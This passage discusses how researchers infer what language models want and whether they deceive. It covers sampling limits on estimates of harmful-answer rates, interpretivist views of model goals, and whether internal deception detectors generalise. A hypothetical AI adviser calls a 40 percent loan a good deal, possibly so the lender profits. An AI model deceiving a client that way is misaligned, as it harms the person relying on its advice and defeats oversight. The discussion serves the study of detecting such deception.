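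Asking the same questions more times does not substitute for asking varied questions. In the recipe experiment, the model answered eight general questions 100 times each without giving a harmful answer. From those 800 answers, ordinary statistics would put the rate of harmful answers below about 0.4 percent, with 95 percent confidence. That limit applies only to those eight questions, and the rate was far higher on the nautical versions.

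### What the model wants

The models in these experiments seem to have a fairly small number of broad dispositions that depend on context. Training them on one topic changes their conduct on others, which would not happen if conduct were stored purely case by case. The evidence also counts against a single stable disposition, because coherence varies from subject to subject and irrelevant cues can bring out quite different conduct. Most of these models are small or now well behind the best, so newer models may be more unified.

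Some philosophers think we can use interpretivism to determine what such a system wants. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply it to ChatGPT in *What Does ChatGPT Want? An Interpretationist Guide*. Lederman had already argued, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, that interpretivists should count a model's behavior as direct evidence of its intentions. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for both internal representations and dispositions to act. Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest that the dispositions are harder to establish, since a model can rank outcomes consistently without acting on the ranking.

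An interpretivist can still attribute a goal to a model whose conduct depends on context. "It helps people, except when a prompt resembles its coding examples" is longer than "it helps people", but still far shorter than a list of replies. Such exceptions are hard to find, though, because nobody reading the model's ordinary conversations would think to add that one.

Smith and colleagues are more pessimistic, although they too adopt the intentional stance. They write that knowing any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions helps to predict the third. With animals, observers can usually assume that the goal is food, safety, fighting or mating, and then infer beliefs from actions. With language models, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain, which makes the attribution "very underdetermined".

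Suppose an AI adviser tells a client that a loan at 40 percent interest is a good deal. It might want to help him and believe that the rate is normal. It might know that the rate is terrible and want the lender to profit. Or it might believe that the client is a character in a story. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing what the adviser believes about interest rates and about its situation, and prompts can change both beliefs. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it held to that claim so firmly that they think its belief about its own identity had really changed.

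The same uncertainty arises in telling a reaction from a plan. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to mislead its owner, or may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is plainly skeptical. Researchers can vary a model's circumstances in this way far more easily than an animal's, but each new prompt may also change what the model believes or lead it to play a role.

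Looking inside a model may not help if its good conduct is stored case by case. A detector that learns to recognize deception from a model's internal activity will work on new cases only if different deceptions have something internal in common. Smith and colleagues give Block's machine as an extreme case in which they do not, because nothing in the table marks the lies as a group. They accept that no real model could be such a table, but warn that more realistic systems might also deceive without any shared mechanism for a detector to find.

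Smith and colleagues still think that researchers will be able to identify strategic deception in AI systems if it occurs, as they have in some animals. They expect to learn more from studying models that act as well as talk. An AI adviser that can move a client's money provides more evidence than one that only comments on it, because its transactions can contradict its statements.
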